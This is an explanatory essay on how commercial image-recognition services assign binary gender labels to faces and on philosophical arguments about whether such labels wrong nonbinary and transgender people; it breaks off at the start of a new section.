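# Binary gender labels in commercial image-recognition services

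## How an image service produces a gender label

Commercial image-recognition services analyse photographs for other companies' software. A developer's program sends a picture to the service through an API (application programming interface, the set of commands by which one program uses another), and the service returns data such as the objects in the picture, the position of each face and a likely age. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google have all sold image services like this, as have smaller firms including Clarifai and Kairos. Many services have also returned a gender label for each face, nearly always "male" or "female", though not all of them still do. The label comes from a gender classifier, a model that assigns a face to one of a fixed set of gender categories. Researchers call this task automatic gender recognition.

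Most customers for gender labels want to know something about strangers. Ngan and Grother (2015) listed several uses in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: digital signs that change their advertisement to suit whoever walks past, counts of men and women in a shop, and the monitoring of gender-restricted areas. Kairos has suggested that dating apps could use the labels to sort users' photographs by gender.

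Critics object that the software sorts everyone into two groups by appearance, and that this wrongs nonbinary and transgender people in particular. Their argument depends on distinctions that the software does not make.

### Sex, gender identity and gender expression

Sex refers to physical traits: chromosomes, hormones, reproductive organs and the secondary characteristics that develop at puberty. Most people are male or female. Intersex people have bodies that do not fully match what is typical of either sex, although birth records generally list them as male or female.

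Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) treats it as a matter of self-identification, so that someone who perceives herself as a woman is a woman. Not everyone accepts that account of what a woman is. Image services face a difficulty either way, because a camera does not record a person's sense of their own gender.

Gender expression is the appearance and behaviour, such as clothes, hair, makeup and manner, that others read as masculine, feminine or neither. What counts as masculine or feminine varies from place to place. Quaresmini and Zanotti give the example of a man in visible makeup, who departs from what many Western societies expect of men but is still a man. Expression is often a good clue to gender identity, but it can mislead.

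A cisgender person's gender identity matches the sex on their birth record, and a transgender person's does not. A trans woman is a woman whose birth record lists her sex as male. Nonbinary people have a gender identity that is not simply man or woman. Some identify with more than one gender, some move between genders, and some have no gender. Many writers count nonbinary people as transgender, though not all nonbinary people describe themselves that way.

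Both people and software can misgender someone, which means describing or treating them as a gender that is not theirs. Quaresmini and Zanotti expect gender classifiers to misgender trans men and women whose faces have features typical of the sex on their birth record, and also people of any gender identity who dress or groom themselves unconventionally, including many cisgender people. The classifier's list includes the right word for a trans woman, and the software may well return it, but neither word correctly states the gender identity of most nonbinary people, so greater accuracy would not help them. Quaresmini and Zanotti also mention people who reject gender categories altogether, and adding more labels would not help them either.

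### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a developer's program sends in a snapshot of someone waiting for a bus. Quaresmini and Zanotti divide what follows into four steps.

The first step is detection, in which the software finds each face in the picture and draws a box around it. The *detect-faces* command in Rekognition, Amazon's image service, finds up to the 100 largest faces in a picture, according to the documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. Each box comes with a confidence score for whether it contains a face. Faces turned away from the camera are harder to find.

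In the second step, pre-processing, the software crops the face, straightens it, scales it to a standard size, evens out the lighting and cuts away the neck and background. The classifier works on this crop. Clarifai's *Appearance Gender Classifer* (the misspelling is the company's), for example, accepts only cropped faces and may do badly on those smaller than about 50 pixels square.

Next, feature extraction turns the crop into numbers. Some methods measure the arrangement of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the chin, while others summarise patterns of light and dark across the whole face. A neural network learns during training which patterns to use. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* calls the resulting list of numbers a "face vector", though it describes a tool for comparing two faces, not the gender classifier. It is hard to establish which features indicate gender.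 Kairos lists heavier brow ridges, thinner lips and squarer jaws as typical of men. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that the research literature is unclear on this point, and that hairstyle seems to play a large part even in systems meant to examine only the face.

In the last step, classification, the model converts the features into a score for "male" and a score for "female", and the service returns the label with the higher score. The only input to the calculation is the image's pixels.

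The service then returns its results as structured data. In AWS's sample output, the entry for one face includes the position of the box, thirty landmark points, the tilt of the head, an age range of 32 to 48, a beard (86% confidence), a calm expression (73%) and, under "Gender", the value "Male" with a confidence of 99.57. The developer decides how to use this data. Their program might store the gender label in a customer profile, or it could add one to a count of men without keeping the face data.

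According to AWS's *Gender* reference page, the prediction is based on how a face looks in a particular image and is not designed to categorise gender identity; a male actor in a long wig and earrings, for example, might be labelled female. AWS considers the prediction best suited to statistics about groups, and advises against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. The returned data does not include this guidance, and the field is simply called "Gender". Rekognition also looks up a stored gender for celebrities it recognises. AWS's *Class* reference for that record lists the possible values as Male, Female, Nonbinary and Unlisted, whereas the prediction from a face has no nonbinary value.

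### Who supplies the training labels

A classifier learns its two categories from examples. Engineers collect a large set of photographs labelled by gender and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) note in *How Computers See Gender*, a study of ten commercial services, that human annotators generally do the labelling. Kairos describes training on thousands of photographs whose gender "was given", but does not say who supplied the labels.

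An annotator labelling a photograph of a stranger can judge only by appearance. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of AI-generated pictures of hospital staff, illustrates this kind of labelling, although its pictures were not training data for a classifier. The researchers sorted the images into male and female by eye. When a surgical mask or head covering hid the usual cues, they voted, and every vote was unanimous. They replaced only 68 of the 15,000 images, mostly because the picture showed two people or nobody.

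That procedure was reasonable for invented people, who have no gender identity to mislabel and whom the image generators had drawn with strongly marked sex characteristics. With real people, it would produce an equally confident label for a nonbinary person, and a unanimous vote would show only that the voters agreed on how the person looked. A model trained on such labels learns to reproduce annotators' judgements of appearance. If the testers' ground truth (the answers that a test counts as correct) also came from annotators, the test would count the model as right whenever it repeated their mistake.

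### The arithmetic of a two-way answer

Because of how it is calculated, the confidence figure measures something narrower than the likelihood that the label is true.

Call the two scores from the last step *m* for male and *f* for female. They can be any numbers, positive or negative. To turn them into percentages, a standard classifier applies a function called softmax, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

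$$p(\text{male}) = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m}+e^{f}}$$

The formula for "female" has *e* to the power *f* on top instead, so the two results always add up to 1. If a face scores 2.0 for male and −1.0 for female, *e* to the power 2.0 is about 7.39 and *e* to the power −1.0 is about 0.37. The result for "male" is 7.39 divided by their sum, 7.76, which is about 0.95. The table repeats the calculation for two other faces.

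| Male score | Female score | Male | Female | Word returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 95% | 5% | male |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 52% | 48% | male |
| −6.0 | −9.0 | 95% | 5% | male |

In the second row, the classifier has almost no basis for preferring either label, but it still returns one. In the third row, both scores are far lower than in the first, yet the percentages are identical because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. Training does not give the overall level of the scores a reliable meaning either, because adding the same amount to both leaves the output unchanged. If a face produced weak evidence for both categories, the percentages would not show it.

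Softmax therefore produces a conditional probability. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) defines the output as the probability of a class given that the input belongs to one of the known classes. A figure of 95% for "male" means that "male" is much the better match if the face must be one of the two. The formula has no term for the chance that neither label fits. Engineers call this the closed-set assumption, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates with a model trained on cats and dogs that works as though no other classes existed.

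Scheuerman and colleagues found evidence of this arithmetic in commercial products. When a service reported a probability for its gender label, it was always at least 0.5, as expected for the larger of two numbers that add up to 1. Kairos returned both numbers, in one case 0.99999 for male and 0.00001 for female. Clarifai also showed both, and for a picture of a young woman standing next to a statue they were 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male, so a difference of about 0.00003 determined the label. Three of the eight services in the study that classified gender, including Microsoft's, returned the label without a probability, so a program using them could not distinguish a near tie from a clear case.

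One remedy is to discard low-confidence answers, which works in some settings. The algorithms that Ngan and Grother tested produced a score on a scale from maleness to femaleness as well as a two-way decision, and an operator can move the cut-off. The operator of a women-only area could set a stricter cut-off for accepting someone as female, but in their test, a cut-off strict enough to be right 99% of the time wrongly rejected 10% of women. Ngan and Grother also describe a face-database search that uses gender to narrow the results only when the score is decisive, and otherwise searches the whole database.

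But a confidence cut-off only addresses doubt about which of the two labels fits, which is a poor guide to whether either does. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, studied what happens when an image-recognition network receives a picture of something outside its list of categories. The network always has a most likely category, so it labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball. Only a small fraction of such pictures got low probabilities, and rejecting low-confidence answers helped only somewhat.

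Images that fit none of a classifier's labels are harder to detect when the labels are genders. A rock does not look much like a baseball, so a detector like Bendale and Boult's, which measures how far an image lies from the training examples, may be able to tell them apart. But a nonbinary person may look exactly like the women, or the men, in the training set. The classifier can then return a score of 99% that accurately reflects whom the face resembles, and the label can still be wrong about the person. A cisgender man with soft features, meanwhile, may score 52% even though his gender is not uncertain.

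### Tags work differently

Most image services also offer tagging, which attaches words such as "tree", "wedding" or "person" to a whole picture. Some of these tags are gendered and are easy to confuse with the face classifier's output, but they are computed differently.

Google's *Neural networks* lesson for developers compares two ways of classifying a picture of a pear. In the first, the model estimates separately whether the picture shows each fruit, giving probabilities of 0.84 for pear, 0.34 for apple, 0.18 for orange and 0.07 for grape. The total, 1.43, can exceed 1 because each probability is calculated separately. In the second, called softmax, the probabilities for the same fruits must add up to 1, and pear gets 0.63. Google warns that softmax assumes each example belongs to exactly one class, so it is unsuitable for a picture of a bowl of mixed fruit.

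Tagging follows the first design. In the example on AWS's *DetectLabels* page, a single flower receives "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each at 99%. The developer sets a minimum confidence, 55% by default, and the service returns every tag that reaches it. A tagging service can therefore return two contradictory gendered words, or none. For the picture of the young woman and the statue, Scheuerman and colleagues found that Clarifai's tags included "boy" at .91 and "girl" at .904, along with "child" at .986 and "adult" at .893. Lists containing "boy", "daughter" and "son" were not unusual.

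Tagging can return no gendered word, which the face classifier cannot do. Tags are still not neutral, because the vocabulary includes words like "woman", "man" and "aunt", and a tag of "woman" can be as wrong about a person as a label of "female". The two features can also give different scores for the same image. Amazon's service tagged one image "female" with a score of .612, while its face classifier labeled it female with a score of .992, and Scheuerman and colleagues concluded that separate models produced the two scores.

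## The argument that gender labels harm people as knowers

If a service returns "Male" for someone who is not a man, the obvious complaint is that the label is wrong. Some philosophers also object that the system replaces people's knowledge of their own gender with a guess from a photograph, and they think this objection holds even if the label does the person no other harm. Whether the objection is fair depends first on what "Male" refers to in the output.

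### What the word could refer to

Suppose the snapshot from the bus stop shows someone with short hair, a beard and a heavy brow, and the service returns "Male" with 99% confidence. "Male" could describe how the person looks, the sex on their birth record or their gender identity. At least four different people could look like this, and the table shows whether "Male" is correct for each of them.

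| Who is in the picture | As a report of appearance | As a report of birth-record sex | As a report of gender identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cisgender man | right | right | right |
| A trans man who takes testosterone | right | wrong | right |
| A nonbinary person, recorded male at birth | right | right | wrong |
| A nonbinary person, recorded female at birth, who takes testosterone | right | wrong | wrong |

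The classifier returns the same word in every row because the pixels are the same. Only the appearance column is right throughout, as expected of software trained on annotators' impressions.

A vendor could at least state whether its label refers to sex, gender identity or appearance. AWS says that its label describes appearance, but Quaresmini and Zanotti complain that companies typically publish nothing to clarify whether their tools classify sex or gender identity. The vocabulary adds to the confusion because the services put "male" and "female" under the heading "Gender", while English speakers use those words for the sex of any animal and tend to use "man" and "woman" for gender.

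### Why a face does not settle gender identity

Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that no classifier could reliably fill in the last column. A photograph shows bodily features and presentation. Both usually correlate with gender identity, but either can vary independently of it, so inferring identity from a face is not guaranteed to be correct. They conclude that the output corresponds at best to sex, and that gender "cannot be inferred" from observable features.

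"Cannot" is stronger than their argument supports. An inference can be good without being certain, and most people are cisgender and look roughly as others expect. The four services that Quaresmini and Zanotti tabulate returned the matching label for about 98% of Instagram photographs tagged #woman or #man. So across a whole population, a face carries a great deal of information about gender identity.

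A more modest claim still holds, and it is probably enough for the argument. The remaining errors are not random, because every two-label classifier mislabels nonbinary people, whichever shop uses it. A better camera or network would not help, because an image does not contain a person's gender identity.

Quaresmini and Zanotti recommend that people who do not know a stranger's gender identity ask for their pronouns. A classifier working from a photograph cannot ask. Quaresmini and Zanotti also object that classifiers treat gender as fixed, although some people's gender identity changes. A photograph may be ten years old and predate such a change.

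### The person's word and the camera's

The argument so far is about accuracy. To extend it to injustice, critics draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge"), which describes a kind of wrong done to people as knowers. Fricker distinguishes two forms.

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice about the speaker's group. Fricker's example comes from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, and she has good evidence, but the fiancé's father discounts it because she is a woman and brushes her off with a remark about female intuition.

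No one disputes Marge's gender in that scene. Henckel (2025), in *You Think You Know Someone*, considers cases where the speaker's gender is disputed. Viola, a trans woman in her thirties, tells her twin brother Sebastian that she is a woman, and he replies that she is not. Henckel calls this identification-based injustice. Sebastian rejects Viola's statement about who she is and treats her making it as a reason to think her deceitful or deluded, so she cannot tell him in any way he would find credible.

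Henckel argues that Viola's word should carry more weight than her brother Sebastian's impression because she has more evidence. Working out that one is trans often takes years of sorting through conflicting experience, under heavy pressure to reach the opposite conclusion, and the person doing it has access to feelings, habits and bodily sensations that nobody else has. The philosopher Talia Bettcher bases this authority on ethics instead. Bettcher argues that people are not reliable experts on their own attitudes, because denial and wishful thinking are common, but that others should defer to them out of respect for their autonomy. Henckel grants that people can be mistaken about their gender but denies that this gives someone else the authority to decide it. To be justified in correcting Viola, Sebastian would have to know her at least as well as she knows herself, judge the evidence without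 prejudice and properly understand the concepts she is using.

A gender classifier meets none of those conditions. It has one crop of one face.

Fricker's theory was about people, and a classifier does not disbelieve anyone. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) explains how philosophers have extended the theory to algorithms. Between people, the injustice is giving a speaker too little credit. When an algorithm is involved, someone must also give the machine too much. If a trans woman has written "female" on her gym membership form, but the software at the door returns "Male" and the receptionist believes the screen, he gives her word too little credit, roughly as Sebastian did with Viola, though he might sincerely blame the computer.

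Gordon Hull, another philosopher, sees a testimonial wrong earlier, in the design of the system. Hull's 2023 work, which Kay and colleagues summarise, criticises physiognomic systems, which infer personal characteristics from how someone looks. Hull holds that some of the proxies used in these systems are unjust as well as inaccurate. A proxy is a measurable thing that stands in for what a system is supposed to measure. For example, a tool that is supposed to predict crime may learn from arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.

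Gender classifiers easily fit the first half of that description, because they learn to reproduce annotators' impressions and the product presents the result as gender. The second half is harder to establish. Bettcher offers one way to do so with the "denial of authenticity", the belief that a trans person's presentation hides a "real" gender that the body would reveal. If a business treats software's reading of visible features as the final judgment on gender, its procedure matches that belief, whatever its staff think of trans people. This makes the proxy unjust, and not just crude, only where the business treats the output as the truth about the person.

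### Two words for everyone

Hermeneutical injustice, Fricker's second form, arises when a society's shared concepts leave out an important part of a group's experience because that group has had little say in forming them. Fricker's best-known case is Carmita Wood, a university employee whom a professor harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Wood lacked the means to say what the harassment was or to understand it fully herself. She and other activists later coined the term.

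Unlike Wood, nonbinary people have words for what they are. In *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, Goetze (2018) argues that Fricker's theory can cover such cases, although several philosophers thought it could not. On Goetze's reading, the shared stock of concepts contains only those that almost anyone can use and expect almost anyone else to understand, so a concept can be well established in one community and still be missing from the shared stock. People who have the concept no longer suffer what Goetze calls the cognitive harm of failing to understand their own experience, but they may still suffer the communicative harm of failing to make others understand it.

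Goetze's main example is Tyler Ford, an activist who is agender, meaning without a gender. At first, Ford had never come across the idea that a person could be neither a man nor a woman. After Ford learned the concept from LGBTQ+ communities, the difficulty came from other people. Strangers looked at Ford's hips and facial hair and wanted to know whether Ford was more a man or a woman. "My words hold my truth," Ford wrote in the *Guardian* in 2015.

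A two-label classifier is more rigid than those strangers. A person who finds "agender" baffling can ask Ford what it means, but a data field that accepts only two values cannot record the answer, so Ford is listed as a man or a woman. Complaining does not help much, because the only available correction is to replace one wrong label with the other. *Automated hermeneutical injustice*, an essay from COHUBICOL, a research project on computation and law, describes the general difficulty: "you cannot contest what you cannot name."

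Hull claims more broadly that classification schemes in facial recognition and similar systems reflect and spread stereotypes almost regardless of how their makers arrive at them. A binary gender scheme is easy to inspect, but it is harder to tell whether its makers lack the missing concepts or have them and leave them out. Amazon plainly has them, because its stored records for celebrities allow "Nonbinary". Gaile Pohlhaus, whose work Henckel discusses, coined the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for the refusal to use concepts that a marginalised group has developed and offered to others.

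That charge would be too hasty here. A company can know a celebrity's gender identity because the celebrity has made it public, and it may leave "nonbinary" out of its face classifier for the reason Quaresmini and Zanotti give, that a face does not show it. The critics' two complaints also conflict. Adding "nonbinary" to the list would answer the complaint about vocabulary but worsen the one about testimony, because the software would then guess from strangers' faces which of them were nonbinary. The complaints are consistent only if the problem is that the scheme has no place to record a person's own answer, or no way to leave the label blank when nobody has asked.

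### Harm without any other loss

A wrong gender label often has no practical consequence, as when a sign shows a shoe advertisement to someone who did not want shoes. Symons and Alvarado (2022) argue in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* that a harm to someone's standing as a knower matters even in such cases, and even if the person benefits overall.

Symons and Alvarado take an example from the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*. Chris is a Black pupil at a mostly white school. His teacher assumes that he must be struggling, gives him extra help, and applies on his behalf for a scholarship meant for children of single parents who rent their homes. Chris tells her that he has two parents and that they own their house. "Sure you do," she says. Chris gains resources, but his teacher refuses to believe him about his own family because of what she assumes about Black children.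 Symons and Alvarado say that this wrong is separate from how a school or society distributes its goods, so an audit of who received what would miss it.

The parallel with gender labels is fairly close. A nonbinary customer might receive a women's discount because of a label and still object that nobody took their word about their gender. But in the scene with Chris, the teacher hears him and dismisses what he says. The customer has a comparable grievance if the shop has their stated gender on file or refuses to hear it. The case is weaker if the shop never learns that the customer had anything to say about their gender.

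Symons and Alvarado also describe a man who did speak up. A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodriguez despite his model record of rehabilitation, citing his score from COMPAS, a program that rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. By comparing his questionnaire with those of other inmates, Rodriguez worked out that one answer was probably responsible for his score. He could not prove it because the company treated its weightings as a trade secret. Symons and Alvarado argue that people in his position are harmed in two ways. They cannot find out what has happened to them, and the authorities treat them as a less credible source of knowledge than a tool. Most gender labels decide far less than a parole hearing, but staff make the same judgment about credibility whenever they trust the output over the person in front of them.

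Symons and Alvarado acknowledge that not every epistemic harm is an injustice. On their definition, the person must lose credibility wrongly and because of a marginal or subordinate social position. A cisgender man with soft features whom the software labels "Female" has a legitimate complaint, but he does not usually belong to a group whose members are routinely disbelieved when they state their gender, as trans people are.

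### Nobody spoke, and software does not listen

Most of the people whom image services label have only walked past a sign and have said nothing about their gender to anyone involved. These cases have no speaker or hearer, so if testimonial injustice requires both, it does not occur in them.

Some writers ignore the difficulty. *Equity Bias* (2026) states that AI systems commit testimonial injustice, and gives the example of recruitment algorithms that rank minority candidates below equally qualified rivals. That is discrimination, but it is unclear whose testimony the algorithm has discounted.

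Henckel's definition strengthens the objection because it requires Viola to express her identity before anyone can dismiss it. If she only thinks "I am a woman", nobody has wronged her in this particular way. Henckel does allow expression without words. A trans woman in conventionally feminine clothes has already conveyed something, and a hostile response to her appearance can be the same injustice. By extension, a label of "Male" contradicts something she has communicated. This reasoning does little to show that a label wrongs the nonbinary person with the beard in the same way, because their appearance gave no hint of their identity.

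*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists about ten forms of epistemic injustice, including "prediscursive" injury, in which conditions undermine someone as a knower before any exchange takes place, for instance by wearing away their trust in themselves. Such injury is a real possibility, since Henckel argues that constant dismissal can make trans people doubt what they know about themselves. But showing that image labels have this effect would require evidence about people's experience, and a single label that the person never sees almost certainly does not have it.

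Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, proposes the concept of "testimonial spurning", in which people cannot use their words to get what they have a right to. Miragoli's example is an asylum seeker who tells the truth and has the right credentials but is still rejected by an automated procedure. The concept applies to the gym door but not to the advertising sign.

The most useful reply for the sign is one that Henckel takes from Emmalon Davis and from Robin Dembroff and Dennis Whitcomb, who argue that people can be harmed in their capacity to be known as well as in their capacity to know. This happens when others' prejudices block, erase or distort knowledge about them, even if they have said nothing. A system that assigns everyone a gender based on their looks leaves its operator with a false belief about the nonbinary passer-by and no reason to check it.

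Another part of the objection is that software has no prejudices. Fricker's account may still apply, because she describes stereotypes as widely held associations between a group and an attribute, which people can hold without believing them. A classifier is more or less a set of learned associations between two gender words and the features of faces. It cannot be blamed, however. Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that because the systems have no intentions, the duty to prevent misgendering falls on those who design, develop and deploy them.

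Testimonial injustice in Fricker's original sense seems to occur only where a person has expressed their gender in some way and somebody lets a label override what they expressed. This covers fewer cases than critics often suggest. The idea of harm to a person's capacity to be known covers more cases, but it is newer and less settled.

### People guess too

People classify strangers by gender on sight, usually in well under a second, and often get trans people wrong. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a 2024 survey in which 59% of nonbinary participants and 25% of trans men and women said that others misgendered them daily. If it is not an injustice for a shop assistant to classify someone's gender on sight, it is not obvious why it should be one for an image-recognition service to do so.

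Quaresmini and Zanotti reply that people can correct their mistakes. Someone says "actually, it's she", and the other person apologises and uses the correct pronoun from then on. A trans man who hopes that strangers will see him as a man is still hurt by the first wrong word, but the apology and correction give him some recognition. Most image services have nothing equivalent, so Quaresmini and Zanotti propose a classifier that users can overrule.

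The argument that people can object to a human's guess but not to a machine's holds for conversations, but it is weaker for the many guesses that people never voice. A clerk who silently counts men and women at the door gives visitors no more chance to object than a camera does, and the clerk's tally will contain the same errors. Some critics would accept this and say that the clerk should not be guessing either. For those who disagree, the remaining difference is scale and permanence. One vendor's classifier applies the same rule in thousands of places, and its output can be stored in a database as if it were fact, while a shop assistant's impression is usually soon forgotten.

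### The label describes only appearance

On this defence, the label "Male" means that most people would take the person in the picture for a man. Self-knowledge then gives people no special authority on whether their label is correct, since others are often better judges of how they look. Viola could agree that she looks like a man in a photograph and still be right that she is a woman.

The reply holds for what the software calculates, and if operators kept to that meaning, the testimonial objection would largely fail. A theatre director checking whether an actor's costume is convincing might want exactly this label. Few advertised uses are like that. The operator of a dating app that sorts its members needs to know who is a woman, and a women-only area is meant for women, not for everyone who looks like a woman in one photograph. In such uses the operator records a judgement of appearance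 as a fact about the person, and the heading "Gender" makes this easy to do.

The objection to having only two labels also partly holds if the labels are taken to describe appearance. Some people look neither clearly male nor clearly female, and a classifier that must return one label or the other misdescribes their looks too.

### The label reports sex

Another defence is that software cannot detect gender identity but was never meant to. *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity*, an article in The College Fix, a conservative American news outlet that covers universities, takes this position. It treats sex as immutable and visible in the structure of the face, and calls gender identity an inner condition that cannot necessarily be determined visually, a point on which it agrees with Quaresmini and Zanotti. The same view of sex appears in academic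 work. Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024), in *From language to algorithm*, found that computer vision research "often falls back on biologically essentialist notions of sex classification".

If that is right, most of the critics' case fails. Nonbinary people have a sex, and for nearly all of them one of the two words is true. A label that reports their sex does not contradict anything they have said about their gender identity. People who think sex is the relevant category for single-sex spaces, or for most purposes, will also consider a list of two labels complete.

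It is doubtful, though, that the software detects sex. The College Fix reports that half of the systems labelled Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, one of the researchers, as a woman. It describes Scheuerman as a long-haired man. Software that recognised sex would have done better. Sex and gender identity match in cisgender people, so only trans people's photographs can show which of the two the labels follow. In the figures that Quaresmini and Zanotti reproduce, four services returned "female" for about 87% of photographs with the hashtag #transwoman, and "male" for about 71% of those with #transman. Software that detected birth-record sex would have produced roughly the opposite results. Defenders can correctly answer that hormones and surgery change faces and that no detector is perfect, but this amounts to saying that the software responds to how people look.

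Reading the label as a claim about sex does not give the camera more authority than the person either. Almost everyone knows what sex their birth record shows, and a guess from a photograph is a poor substitute for asking. People who want checks at the door of a women's changing room will say that some men would lie. That is a reason to distrust some answers, but it does not make the camera accurate. In Ngan and Grother's test, a cut-off strict enough for such checks rejected one woman in ten.

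Henckel holds that Sebastian wrongs Viola because she knows that she is a woman, a claim that no test of a classifier could settle. Someone who thinks that being a woman is a matter of sex will say that Viola is mistaken about what the word means, that Sebastian has correctly declined to believe something false, and that she has lost no credit she deserved. Fricker's theory cannot settle the disagreement either, because applying it requires already knowing how much credit the speaker deserved. The claim that a label of "Male" wrongs a trans woman as a knower therefore depends on accepting that she is a woman, or at least that her word should carry more weight than her appearance. Readers who accept neither can still make the narrower criticism that the software identifies sex unreliably.

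### Nobody sees the label

Suppose neither the person nor any member of staff ever learns of the label. The program adds one to a count of men and deletes the image. It is hard to say whom this has harmed.

Critics answer in part that people often cannot see what has been done with their data, and that this is itself a problem. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* argues that automated profiling can keep people from interpreting important parts of their own experience, because each person sees only the treatment tailored to them. A nonbinary shopper who keeps getting advertisements for men's razors may never learn that a camera is the reason, and so has nothing specific to complain about. In this example, though, the label still affects the shopper through the advertisements.

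Goetze's account helps the critics less than it first appears to. It treats a gap in other people's concepts as only a background condition for hermeneutical injustice, which happens when someone tries to make their experience understood and fails, or goes through it without the concepts to understand it. By that standard, using a hidden counter with two gender categories preserves the conditions for hermeneutical injustice but does not inflict it on each person who walks past.

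The count itself is a better place to look for harm. If a museum has 10,000 visitors and 100 of them are nonbinary, any two-label counter will record all 100 as men or women, however accurate it is about everyone else. This happens even if no visitor sees a label. If the museum then uses the figures to plan its toilets, forms or advertising, it will do so believing that it has no nonbinary visitors. Davis, Dembroff and Whitcomb would recognise this as a harm to a group's capacity to be known. This argument is separate from the claim that a label confers a social status on an individual.

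If nobody keeps the count or acts on it, very little of the argument remains. A critic can still say that the engineers should not have built the system, but it would be odd to call the passer-by a victim of injustice.

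## The argument that a classifier acts like an institution

Several critics of gender classifiers argue that when the software's labels determine what people can do, it exercises the kind of power that registrars, schools and licensing offices have when they sort people and apply different rules to each group. If a gate opens only for people whom the software labels "Female", the label has much the same effect as an official's stamp. This complaint differs from epistemic injustice, because a person can be kept out even if everyone nearby believes what they say about their gender.

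### How others confer a status

The philosopher Ásta set out a detailed theory of such sorting in her 2018 book *Categories We Live By*. Her main example, according to VanKammen and Rea's *A Dilemma for Conferralism*, is the strike in baseball. If the batter does not swing, the umpire should call a strike when the ball passes through an area above home plate. On Ásta's theory, the umpire's call makes the pitch a strike. If the umpire misjudges the ball's path and wrongly calls a strike, the batter is still one strike closer to being out.

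Ásta calls this conferral. Other people give someone a social status because they think that person has a certain feature, the base property, which the person may not have. The status consists of constraints and enablements, which are what it prevents the person from doing and what it allows. It exists within a context, as a strike does within a baseball game.

Ásta calls a status institutional when an authority grants it. For example, an official at California's Department of Motor Vehicles judges that an applicant meets the requirements and grants a driving licence, which carries legal rights until someone revokes it. She calls a status communal when people with informal standing grant it, as when pupils decide who is popular. A communal status brings influence, or the lack of it, instead of legal rights. Nobody appoints the pupils, and they need not announce a decision. VanKammen and Rea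 note that pupils can make someone an outcast by how they behave, even if none of them explicitly believes that the person is one.

Ásta regards gender as communal. In one context, people are trying to detect the sex recorded at birth, in another how someone's body looks, and in a third the person's part in preparing food. One person can therefore have different genders in different contexts. Ásta has a separate term for the category a person identifies with, so her theory can describe someone whose social position differs from the one they would claim.

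### Gender words as actions

Kukla and Lance (2022), in *Telling Gender*, reach a related conclusion from the philosophy of language. Some sentences look like statements of fact but do something else. The chair of a meeting, for example, ends it by saying that it is adjourned. Such sentences work only when the right person says them. Someone who runs through a maternity ward shouting names at the babies has not named any of them. Kukla and Lance call this kind of failure a misfire.

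Kukla and Lance argue that calling someone a woman works in much the same way. They imagine a village with no tradition of adoption, where a family takes in an orphaned baby. Later a neighbour tells the child that these are not her real parents, and she insists that they are. The two disagree about how the village should treat the family, not about who gave birth to her. Kukla and Lance think disputes about whether someone is a woman are usually of this kind. Calling a person a woman holds her to many expectations about clothes, voice, work, sport and toilets. One remark does little, but constant repetition keeps people in their social positions.

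Unlike Ásta, Kukla and Lance take no position on what gender is. On their account, calling a trans woman a man puts her in a man's social position and leaves open what her gender is. Readers who think that calling someone a woman reports a biological fact may find the comparison with adoption unpersuasive. Kukla and Lance do allow that a speaker can do two things with one sentence, as when someone says a room is hot both to describe it and to ask somebody to open a window.

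### People who do not fit the categories

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied how classification systems affect the people in them, and Scheuerman and colleagues apply two of their concepts to gender classifiers. One is torque, the strain on people whose bodies and identities are out of sync with the system's categories. A trans man whose bank, employer and passport office each updated his record in a different year would experience this strain, and a camera that still labeled him "Female" would add to it.

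The other concept is the residual category, the "other" box for whatever the scheme leaves out. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, object that such boxes silence people and lump different groups together. A two-label classifier has no "other" box, so it labels nonbinary people as male or female.

Companies can also override a person's stated gender without image recognition. Scheuerman and colleagues cite research by Rena Bivens and Oliver Haimson on Facebook, which gave users more gender options for their profiles but kept fitting nonbinary genders into two categories for advertisers.

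### What critics claim about the software

Dong and Wang bring together several writers who connect gender prediction with institutional power. Sonia Katyal and Jessica Jung argue that gender prediction strengthens the control of governments and companies, for example when platforms suppress LGBTQ+ content. Dean Spade coined the term "administrative violence" for the harm that the administrative state does to trans and nonbinary people, and Anna Lauren Hoffmann extended the idea to data systems. Os Keyes, who reviewed the research on automatic gender recognition in 2018, warned that somebody might use the technology to police toilets. Keyes called a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms". An essay in Logic Magazine describes how the label passes to other systems, which use it to choose advertisements or decide who may enter a gendered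 space.

Dong and Wang hold that every gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree, because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They think a prediction should not override what a person says. They still accept some uses, mainly to measure discrimination where no reasonable alternative exists.

Ásta's theory is about what people and institutions do, but the critics' claim can be stated fairly exactly in its terms. When an organisation acts on a gender label, the labelled person gains a status in its system that permits some things and prevents others. That status depends on how the software classifies their appearance, whatever their gender identity. A stronger version holds that the label changes the person's gender in that context. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) makes the sweeping claim that algorithmic classification in general is either an advantage or a hindrance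 to any individual. Two hypothetical systems show where these claims hold.

### A ticket machine

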